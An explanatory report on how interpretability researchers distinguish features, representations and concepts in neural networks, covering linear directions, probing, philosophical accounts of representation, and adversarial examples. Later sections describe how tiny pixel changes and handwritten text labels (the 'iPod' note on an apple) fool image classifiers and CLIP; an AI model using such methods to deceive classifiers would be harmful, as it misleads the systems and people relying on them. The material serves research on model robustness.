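# Features, representations and concepts inside neural networks: how they differ and how to tell which one a model has

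## What researchers find inside a network, and the three words for it

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. The language models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Nobody decides in advance what any particular weight should stand for, so people who want to know how a model arrives at its output have to study its internal computations, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers run text or images through a network, record the numbers it computes along the way, and then find and name patterns in those numbers that correlate with something recognisable, such as a curved edge in a photograph, a plural noun or a false statement.

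When researchers name a pattern of activity inside a network "plural", the name can cover very different findings. The pattern may only correlate with plural nouns. The model may depend on it to choose between "goes" and "go". Or the model may use the same pattern in translation, question answering and any other task where grammatical number matters. Researchers call these findings "features", "representations" or "concepts", but they do not agree on which word goes with which finding.

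### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and outputs a new list. Each entry in the list is a neuron, and the whole list for a given input is the activation. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation at every layer. In BERT, an older Google language model, each activation has 768 entries.

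Two entries are enough to show the idea. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that at the word "dogs" in "The dogs barked" its activation is (2, 1). Two numbers fix a point on graph paper, so the activation is an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is another arrow on the same paper, of length 1, which stays put whatever the input. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8). To find how far the activation points along it, multiply entry by entry and add:

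2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

This sum, the dot product, is the strength of the activation along that direction. Suppose "dog" in "The dog barked" gives (−0.4, −2.2). The strength is −0.24 − 1.76 = −2.0. If plural nouns in general have strengths well above zero and singular nouns well below, (0.6, 0.8) starts to look like a plural direction.

A single neuron is a special case of a direction, since the dot product with (1, 0) returns the first entry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for places where the network applies its non-linear function to each entry separately, because only there are the individual entries special. Elsewhere, someone could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and the model would compute the same thing with completely different entries. This is possible in the residual stream,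 the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output.

What strength measures depends on the property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that strength may track degree for a property like loudness. But nothing can be the Golden Gate Bridge to a greater or lesser degree, so in that case strength is closer to a measure of how strongly the input evokes the bridge.

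### An activation as a sum of directions

The numbers in the example were not arbitrary. Suppose a second direction, (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the plural one, goes with the past tense. Then

(2, 1) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6)

which is plural at strength 2 plus past tense at strength 1. Turn the plural strength from 2 to −2, leave the tense alone, and the sum is (−0.4, −2.2), the activation for "dog". Change only the tense, from 1 to −1, and the sum is (0.4, 2.2). The first neuron has dropped from 2 to 0.4 although the noun is as plural as before, so anyone reading that neuron by itself would get number and tense mixed together.

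The linear representation hypothesis says that a network's activations are approximately weighted sums of directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where h(x) is the activation for input x, each φ is a direction, and each α is the strength of that direction on that input. The hypothesis requires only the storage to be linear, so working out whether a subject is plural may still take several layers of non-linear computation. Elhage and colleagues expect the result to be stored along a direction because layers mostly multiply and add, and a neuron in the next layer can read a property stored that way in a single step. Since a model must represent far more properties than a layer has neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles. The usual proposal, superposition, is that they overlap slightly and the model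 still works despite the interference.

The idea owes much of its appeal to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to words. In the best-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But results on such analogies were uneven. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on an early test and under 30% on a larger one.

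The strong form of the hypothesis, that every property has a direction, is probably false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers for addition on a spiral. The weak form, that some properties have directions, has plenty of support, but it is hard to see what would refute it, since a failure for one property doesn't rule out directions for others. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the property and the dataset. Their best example is a small network trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish black stones from white in its activations were 62–75% accurate. When the researchers changed the property to "my stone" versus "your stone", accuracy on the same network reached 99%.

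A plain sum also loses order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that adding vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same total as adding them for 2, 7 and 1. Grammar has the same problem, since "the dog near the cats" and "the dogs near the cat" each contain one singular and one plural noun, but only the second takes "are". To store that the *subject* is plural, a model has to tie grammatical number to a position in the sentence. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks do this by multiplying a vector for the content with a vector for its position before adding the results.

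### Four things called a feature

Ask what a "plural feature" is, and interpretability researchers will give at least four answers.

Some researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as plurality. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on continual learning, defines a feature as a "specific, often highly non-linear, pattern in the input data" that a layer encodes.

Others mean a neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In*, an essay that set much of the field's vocabulary, that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors". Those detectors are individual neurons in an image classifier. The same classifier has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which is one reason many researchers moved on to other units.

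"Feature" now most commonly means a direction in activation space, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the first network's activations, and each latent is one entry in that dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write, "A feature is simply a subspace", meaning a line, plane or larger flat piece of activation space. They treat whether the subspace means anything as a separate question.

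Finally, a feature can be a basic step of the network's algorithm, something like a variable in a program. Olah and colleagues were also aiming for this when they called features "the fundamental unit of neural networks", which weights join into circuits. This use assumes that there is one right way to divide the algorithm into parts, which the two-neuron layer makes doubtful. Two variables, number and tense, fit all four of its activations, but so do four cases (singular past, plural past, singular present, plural present) with a direction for each. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see no need for a single true decomposition and would judge each one by what it helps researchers explain, predict and change.

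Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature". The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it includes things like a mixture of cat and car. The second, "a property that humans understand", would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has discovered but no chemist has named. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. It also defines something in the input in terms of the network's neurons.

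### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish between the vehicle and the content of a representation. The philosopher Iwan Williams brought this distinction to interpretability in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). The vehicle is the thing inside the network that represents something, and the content is the object, property or relation outside the network that it represents. In the running example, the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the content, if the direction is named correctly, is that the subject is plural. Williams points out that Olah and colleagues use "feature" for both. They write in one sentence that networks "consist of" features, and in another that a neuron recognises "dog related features", which are parts of dogs.

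Using the same word for a vehicle and its content makes it easy to mistake evidence about the vehicle for evidence about the content. For example, a researcher might find a direction whose strength separates plural sentences from singular ones. The direction is a candidate vehicle, but its content is still open, because "the subject is plural", "some noun so far is plural" and "some word so far ends in -s" are true of many of the same English sentences. Calling the direction "the plural feature" assumes one of these without a test to tell them apart.

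### Three working definitions

In this report, a *feature* is an internal pattern (a neuron, a direction or a latent) that responds to some property, whether or not the model uses it. A *representation* is a pattern that carries information about a property and that the model uses as information about that property, so it can be wrong. A *concept* is a representation that serves many tasks and contexts, combines with other representations, and affects what the model decides.

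Other researchers define these words differently, and nothing in the networks determines which definitions to use. Joshi and colleagues' definition of a feature is at least as undemanding as the one above. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" what it is named after, which makes it nearly a representation. For Beckmann and Queloz, features are functional analogues of human concepts. Across these three recent works, "feature" therefore covers the whole range from feature to concept as defined here. The use of "representation" varies too, and Williams and colleagues observe that machine-learning papers often apply it to any intermediate activation. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for a reusable unit of information, which is a kind of content, whereas the definition above makes it an internal pattern with a certain role. The three definitions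 used here are attractive because each adds a claim that an experiment could fail to support. Their boundaries are not sharp, though, since nobody can say how many tasks count as "many".

### The plural subject, three times over

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied grammatical number in BERT. BERT had to fill in a missing verb, as in "The boy that holds the keys [goes/go] to the movies", where the distracting plural "keys" sits between the subject and its verb. The researchers first trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict number from BERT's activations. The probe removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of both nouns and verbs at every layer. By the definitions above, this establishes a feature. But the researchers warn that such an encoding may be "spurious", meaning that the probe can use it but BERT doesn't.

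Lasri and colleagues tested this by erasing the direction. In the two-neuron layer, this would mean subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The plural strength is now zero and the past tense is intact. They repeated the step with one direction after another until no linear probe could recover number, then checked whether BERT still preferred the right verb. They concluded that BERT does rely on a linear encoding of number for agreement. That makes the encoding a representation, which means it can be wrong. If "keys" pushes the strength up and the model produces "go", the pattern has misrepresented a singular subject as plural. They also found that BERT keeps number for nouns and number for verbs in separate subspaces, so it has at least two plural directions.

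Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) give evidence of broader representations, shared across languages, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained sparse autoencoders on two models, the mostly English Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, they picked the 32 latents with the most influence on a probe, and found overlaps between languages of up to 50%. When they removed every latent shared by at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%. They then forced a single latent to an extreme value while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For some properties, this often changed the property in the translation, for example from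 singular to plural, and it rarely affected the other properties they checked.

This shows sharing across languages and an effect on translation, but it falls short of a concept in the sense above. Some latents that strongly changed the probe's output did not change the generated text to match. The forced values were usually outside the range the model produces by itself, and the output was sometimes nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also did not try question answering. An easy test would be to give the model "The dogs that chased the cat barked", ask whether one animal barked or several, and see whether forcing the same latent changes the answer.

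### What to ask of a named pattern

The four questions that follow apply well beyond grammar. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, which Anthropic's researchers found in their model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, is a good test case for them. Beckmann and Queloz discuss it at length.

The latent reached its strongest values only when that particular bridge was in the input, so "bridge" or "famous landmark" would have been too broad a name for it.

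Does it hold up when the input changes? It responded to descriptions that never named the bridge, in several languages, and to pictures.

When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the model uses the latent. The experiment shows that the latent can drive the output, but the model never reaches that value unaided, so it is harder to infer what the latent contributes at ordinary strengths, such as when someone asks about San Francisco. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that being able to read refusal off a layer does not justify the claim that the model represents refusal there, and that being able to induce refusal at that layer does not show that it is *the* refusal mechanism.

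Does the model use the same latent in other tasks? For the bridge, that would mean finding that the model uses it to plan a drive north from San Francisco, work out where a photograph was taken, or reject a false claim about who built the bridge.

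## What makes an internal state a representation

Under the working definition, an internal state is a representation only if it carries information about something, the model uses that information, and the state can be in error. Harding (2023) collected these three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and turned them into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers disagree about whether a representation must meet all three. Even when a state does, it can still be unclear exactly what it represents.

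### A noun taken for a verb

Harding imagines a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, which wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", when here it is a noun. This explanation sounds plausible, but it commits the researcher to several claims about BERT's activations.

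For a network's internal states to represent parts of speech, some pattern in them must at least carry information about parts of speech. This means that knowing the state of the pattern reduces uncertainty about whether a word is a noun or a verb. Suppose half the words in a sample are nouns and half are verbs, so the uncertainty about a randomly chosen word is 1 bit. If the pattern indicates the right part of speech for 90% of the nouns and 90% of the verbs, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the pattern carries about 0.53 bits of information.

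This is a weak requirement, since almost everything correlates with something. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that it is also symmetric. The part of speech carries exactly as much information about the pattern as the pattern does about the part of speech, yet nobody thinks nouns represent BERT's activations.

Harding therefore also requires that BERT use this information when it judges the sentence. If it doesn't, a verb-like state at "waltzes" did not contribute to the wrong judgment, and the researcher's explanation fails even though a probe could decode "verb" from the activation.

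Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. If BERT misclassified the noun "waltzes" as a verb, the pattern at that word would be in its usual state for verbs, and later layers would process the sentence as though it had two verbs in a row. Harding distinguishes this from having no representation. A model whose activations carried no information about parts of speech might reject the same sentence, but not because it had misclassified a noun as a verb. If BERT did make that error, changing only the pattern from "verb" to "noun" should make its output more accurate. Harding's formal test of misrepresentation builds on this idea.

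Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt all three criteria and write, "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." In their test for misrepresentation, researchers copy information about a property from one input's activation into another's, and check whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having the property. If it does, that is good evidence that the activation affects the output. But the intervention alone doesn't show what the activation should have been tracking, and we need to know that before we can call the result a misrepresentation.

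### A standard of correctness

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) bases the standard on the tasks a system performs. A system has what Shea calls a task function if it produces some outcome robustly, in varied conditions, and some process has stabilised that behaviour. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to the organism's survival. In the simplest case, an internal state represents a property if its correlation with that property helps explain how the system achieves the task. Harding uses this account to motivate the three criteria.

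One of Shea's examples is a squirrel that can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. A description of its nerves and muscles would differ for each attempt. Saying that the squirrel represents the feeder's location explains all the attempts at once, and saying that it has the location wrong explains a miss. This is why Harding wants misrepresentation on the list. People usually look inside a language model because it has failed at something, and a notion of representation that only explained success would help them little.

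Shea's account can be hard to apply to a trained network, even though training optimises an explicit score. BERT, for example, first learned to fill in missing words and only later to judge grammar. If filling in words stabilised the pattern for parts of speech, it isn't obvious that grammar judgements should determine whether that pattern is correct. Users can also describe a new task to a modern model in a prompt, and Harding leaves open whether learning from a prompt counts as stabilising anything in Shea's sense.

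### Representation as information, as usable, as used

Many researchers use the word "representation" without requiring any of this. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, doubt that one definition would satisfy even all of them, and instead sort existing uses into three levels.

At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Your heart rate represents your excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the input. This is roughly what "feature" means in the working definitions. With this definition, engineers can study, for example, whether a layer keeps everything a task requires and discards the rest, without first settling whether the layer represents anything in a stricter sense.

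But Level 1 has trouble accounting for mistakes. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right. We would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, but their brain states carry just as much information about its location as before. Level 1 also doesn't determine which of several correlated things a state represents. By its standard, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

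At Level 2, a representation must carry information that the system could use, because the information is relevant to the system's goals, is in a format the system could read, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but no simple decoder can extract it. Later visual areas make it linearly decodable. These areas can only preserve or lose information about the image, so their purpose is hard to see at Level 1, but at Level 2 they add a usable format. Level 2 is also the right level for engineers who want to retrain a network for a new task, since they need the information to be accessible, whether or not the old task relied on it.

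At Level 2, a state can be wrong about what it represents, if we assume a purpose for it. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, it represents "face or outlet" without error. At Level 2, if we assume its purpose is to find people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. But the scientist has to specify the purpose, and usually the decoder too, and the state may still not affect anything the system does.

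Level 3 requires that effect. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, many of its cells may carry information about direction, but neuroscientists single out the middle temporal area because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgement. Research at this level can explain how a system does something and can trace an error to a specific state. However, causes are hard to isolate in a brain, though much easier in a network, where researchers can set any activation they like. Level 3 also excludes states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but doesn't yet understand.

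Baker and colleagues warn that the later levels are not more correct than the earlier ones, and that work at Level 3 is not necessarily stronger. That seems right for research programmes. But at a 2024 neuroscience conference, they informally polled visitors to their poster on the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some think at Level 3 and publish at Level 2, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small, but it suggests how overclaiming could happen. For example, "BERT rejected the sentence because it represented 'waltzes' as a verb" is a Level 3 claim, and evidence from a decoder can't establish it, whatever the researcher means by "represent" elsewhere.

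What a state represents also depends on who uses it. Baker and colleagues allow the user to be the whole system, one of its parts or an outsider. If someone recorded your brain activity and used it as a password, it would stand for your identity, whatever it represented in your brain. A researcher who trains a probe on BERT is likewise an outside user of BERT's activations, so the probe's success shows that the researcher can use them.

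### An accurate map and a lost driver

Yetman objects to the machine-learning habit of calling any intermediate activation a "representation", and quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who called the result "an utterly vacuous outlook" because every cause between input and output would qualify. The engineers' best defence is that they rarely need a stronger sense of the word, since comparing layers is Level 1 work. Harding doesn't object to the loose usage itself, but points out that explanations like the one about "waltzes" depend on the stronger sense, and that such explanations are very common in machine-learning papers.

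Yetman thinks the stronger sense is worth having because a system could work without representations. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives correct answers but can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman responds to some critics who think language models are enormous tables of this kind by citing the network trained on Othello moves. When its developers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree and tested it on games from the whole tree, 99.98% of its moves were legal. Memorised sequences can't easily explain that result. Yetman treats such results as strong hints of representation rather than proof.

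Yetman's own account has four conditions. The state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman deliberately leaves misrepresentation out of the criteria, arguing that it doesn't explain failure by itself because accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Even with a perfect map of Toronto, you will reliably get lost if you always hold it with north pointing south. If your map has the highways right and everything else wrong, you will still do as well as anyone as long as you only drive on highways.

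The maps do refute the claim that failure always comes from misrepresentation. The first version of Harding's paper came close to making that claim when it said that "precisely misrepresentation" explains a model's failure on an input. A later version calls misrepresentation one source of failure and says that it typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The criterion requires only that error be possible, which Yetman's example also requires, since a map that is wrong about the side streets misrepresents them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a better role for this third criterion, as a test that a theory of representation fails if it doesn't allow for error. Information and use, by contrast, help determine what a state represents.

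Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. A map of Toronto should help explain how you get between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If a state represents something only for a particular task, a claim about it explains much less. In Harding's favour, every experiment records activations on some task, and without a task it is hard to say what would count as an error. Yetman accepts that the restriction is not a serious fault in an account meant for running tests. The two positions are compatible if a claim that goes beyond one task needs evidence from more than one task. For example, testing BERT on grammar judgments can show that it represents parts of speech during that task, but not that it uses the same pattern when it translates.

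### "Kill humans" and "don't kill humans"

Chalmers thinks that even a complete list of the concepts active in a model would leave out what matters most. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". To tell the two systems apart, researchers need to know which proposition (something that can be true or false) each one represents. They also need to know a system's attitude to the proposition, such as whether it represents an earthquake as having happened or has an earthquake as its goal.

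Chalmers uses a weak standard for attitudes that doesn't require a mind. By this standard, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. This is his answer to the objection that attitudes such as belief and desire require a mind, so looking for them in a network assumes too much. Yetman and Harding both set beliefs and desires aside and consider only states of a system's parts, which is a reasonable way to keep the problem manageable.

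Still, by allowing for error, Harding's account moves some way towards treating representations as propositions. "Verb" by itself is neither true nor false. BERT's error is something like "this word is a verb", so the pattern has to attach the property to a particular word.

A representation's attitude, meaning whether it describes something or gives an instruction, is harder to identify. Suppose a plural pattern is present where the verb should be in "The boy that holds the keys [goes/go] to the movies". The pattern could be a description, "the subject is plural", or an instruction, "produce a plural verb". In both cases, a probe could detect it, and forcing it up or down would change the verb. A follow-up sentence that begins with "he" or "they" would be more informative, because the right pronoun depends on the description, not on an instruction about one verb.

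### What the frog's cells represent

Biologists faced the problem of content long before anyone probed a language model. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. They used magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere placed in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects with a curved edge. A dark square 8 degrees wide produced no response if it entered the fibre's field of view edge first, but a good one if it entered corner first.

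Lettvin and colleagues then waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

The frog is less selective than that name suggests. Lettvin and colleagues note that it will leap at any moving object the size of an insect or worm, and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. In a pond, small dark moving things are often flies, and flies are food. So do the cells represent a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food?

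Showing that the frog uses the signal doesn't settle whether the signal represents a small dark moving thing, a fly or food. Baker and colleagues treat it as long established that the frog's visual brain controls its strike at prey, and report that the argument about content continues anyway. The strike is the same on all three readings, which differ only over what counts as a mistake. Snapping at a lead pellet is a mistake if the signal represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing. Snapping at an edible beetle is a mistake only if the signal represents a fly.

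Experimenters can try to narrow the answer by changing the input. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts just as they hunted worms, when the two shared only their general shape and movement. The natural inference is that the frog relies only on what worms and cutouts have in common, which favours "small moving thing". (Cardboard is an unnatural stimulus, so the frog might be using a different mechanism for it.)

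Shea replies that a state needn't represent whatever triggers it, and asks why the behaviour survived. Ancestral frogs that struck at small dark things did well because they often caught something nourishing. The state's correlation with dark spots helps explain this only because dark spots go along with flies, so Shea prefers "fly" to "dark spot" as the content. "Food" would be too broad, because frogs have separate mechanisms for other prey and the label would hide that difference. The content also includes location, since different cells send the tongue to different places. Shea still can't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and settles for something "flyish" at a certain place. Shea doesn't consider this a defect in the theory, because nothing in so simple a system would make the distinction matter.

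Whether you say the frog's internal state represents a small dark moving thing or a fly depends partly on what you want to know. "Small dark moving thing" better predicts what the frog will do around lead pellets, but you need "fly" or "food" to say that something has gone wrong when it swallows them.

Researchers can gather more evidence about what a state represents in a network than in a frog. To find out whether a plural pattern tracks plural subjects or words that end in -s, they can test it on "children" and "bus". They can force the pattern and see whether pronouns change along with verbs. They can even investigate its history by retraining a small network on text in which the candidate properties no longer occur together. Testing the network on more tasks should help too. Shea argues that the rough sense of number animals use to compare collections represents number rather than total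 surface area, because only number explains its success with so many kinds of object.

Chalmers asks whether a language model's states are only about words or also about the world, a question he calls tricky. "The scissors are on the table" has a plural subject but describes a single object. Suppose the plural pattern is as strong at "scissors" as at "dogs", and suppressing it makes the model write "is" but doesn't change its answer when asked how many objects are on the table. Then the pattern is probably about grammar, not about how many things there are.

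## Brittle signals: patterns that predict well and break easily

A "plural" pattern that actually tracked the ending -s would classify most English nouns correctly but get the exceptions wrong. Image classifiers have a more extreme version of this problem. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier label a dog as a cat. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples, and for years mostly treated them as aberrations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of them exploit signals that do predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse.

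### Useful and robustly useful

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a choice between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Let x be an image, y its correct label (+1 for a cat, −1 for a dog), and D the distribution the labelled images come from. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, so it need not be a pattern inside a network. They shift and scale each f to have mean 0 and variance 1 over D.

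A feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over images and labels from D, and ρ (rho) is a threshold above zero. The product y · f(x) is positive when f(x) has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how well the two agree.

A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ (delta) is a change added to the image, and γ (gamma) is another threshold above zero. "Inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that any allowed δ can produce for that image. Researchers choose which changes to allow, such as those that alter no pixel by more than 2% of the brightness range. In effect, an opponent picks the most damaging allowed change for each image before the results are averaged. A feature is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the label on ordinary images and the opponent can push the average below zero.

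Suppose half the images are cats, half are dogs, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. One feature is ear shape, scored +1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ones. If this score matches the label on 90% of images, the feature's usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If no allowed change can move the score by more than 0.1, its robust usefulness is at least 0.7.

Now suppose most cat photographs also contain a faint checkerboard, in which pixels are alternately 0.01 brighter and 0.01 darker, and most dog photographs contain the reverse pattern. The checkerboard is scored as +1 or −1, and its score matches the label on 95% of images. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is better than the ears. But an opponent who can change each pixel by 0.02 can add the wrong checkerboard to each image at twice the original strength. This shifts the score by 2 in the wrong direction, so the average drops to 0.9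 − 2 = −1.1.

Ordinary training optimizes a classifier for accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears over checkerboards. Adversarial training favors ears because researchers add the most damaging changes to the training images and train the classifier to label the changed images correctly too.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real classifiers use such signals. For each training image, such as a photograph of a dog, they picked a class at random, such as "cat". They used a trained classifier to find a small change to the image that made the classifier label it "cat", then saved the altered photograph with that label. To people, the resulting training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier only on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

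The classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Guessing would get 10%, and normal training got 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it scored 87.9%, against 96.6% for normal training. The small changes must therefore have contained information that a classifier can use to recognize real cats and dogs.

In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog image might be relabeled "cat". The visible dog then predicted the label "cat" perfectly during training, and a classifier that relied on it would label ordinary dogs "cat" in the test. The new classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet. It had learned the brittle signals even though a robust one predicted the training labels just as well.

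### What later work kept and revised

The central result has held up. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that initially sceptical research groups replicated and extended it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed relabelling. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Their classifiers reached 59.24% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50%.

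Some of the accuracy may come from faint robust cues, which people would recognise if they were stronger. A small change towards "cat", for example, might make a dog look very slightly like a cat. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such cues could account for at least 23.5% out of 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. This explanation applies less to the fixed relabelling, because the robust cues in those images point mainly to the wrong answer.

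Not all adversarial examples exploit predictive signals. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether images altered to fool the original also fooled the copies. If an image fools only the classifier it was made for, the alteration probably exploits a flaw specific to that classifier's weights. When the researchers deliberately produced such images, flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the original answer about 86% of the time. A new classifier trained on these images, with random labels, scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing.

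Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained classifier used, and reported that ordinary training on these images produced a robust classifier. This result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues allowed changes of about 3% of the brightness range, an adversarially trained classifier was right 61.6% of the time, but one trained on the rebuilt images was right only 2.0% of the time. The rebuilt images still contained brittle signals, so it seems researchers can't cleanly separate a dataset into robust and brittle parts.

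For deciding what to call a concept, the most important revision is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023). They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then measured how well a simple classifier could sort ordinary images using what each network had learned, and divided that score by the score after training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was at least 0.791 for robust features under every method, but as low as 0.307 for non-robust features. They call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training. A network can use such a shortcut, but it helps with too little else to be a good basis for a concept.

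### Brittleness from crowded directions

Other researchers look for the cause in how networks store information. Under superposition, directions overlap, so an input that slightly raises many unrelated directions can raise a target direction a lot. For example, suppose 50 directions each have a dot product of 0.1 with a "cat" direction. Raising each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the "cat" strength, even if the input contains no cat.

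Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small networks with more superposition were easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they could only test the effect of adversarial training, and had to use the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a rough measure of superposition. The results were consistent with those from the small networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, so their account adds to the one based on brittle signals in the data.

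*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones to store, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This result is suggestive, but the strong inputs were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and real images don't divide so clearly into strong and weak inputs.

If superposition is part of the cause, a direction can be easy to disturb even when it is labeled correctly. The "cat" direction in the example could track cats accurately in every ordinary photograph, and later layers could use it as information about cats. An adversarial example would then make the network misrepresent the picture, but it wouldn't show that the direction had represented checkerboards rather than cats.

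### An apple with a paper label

CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on images together with text, had neurons that looked much more like concepts. Goh, Olah and colleagues named one of them after Spider-Man in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). According to OpenAI, it responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character. OpenAI compared it to the "Halle Berry" neuron that neuroscientists found in a human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name.

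CLIP was easy to fool because it responded to writing in images. Its "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known case, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because someone had attached a handwritten note that said "iPod". Goh and colleagues also wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

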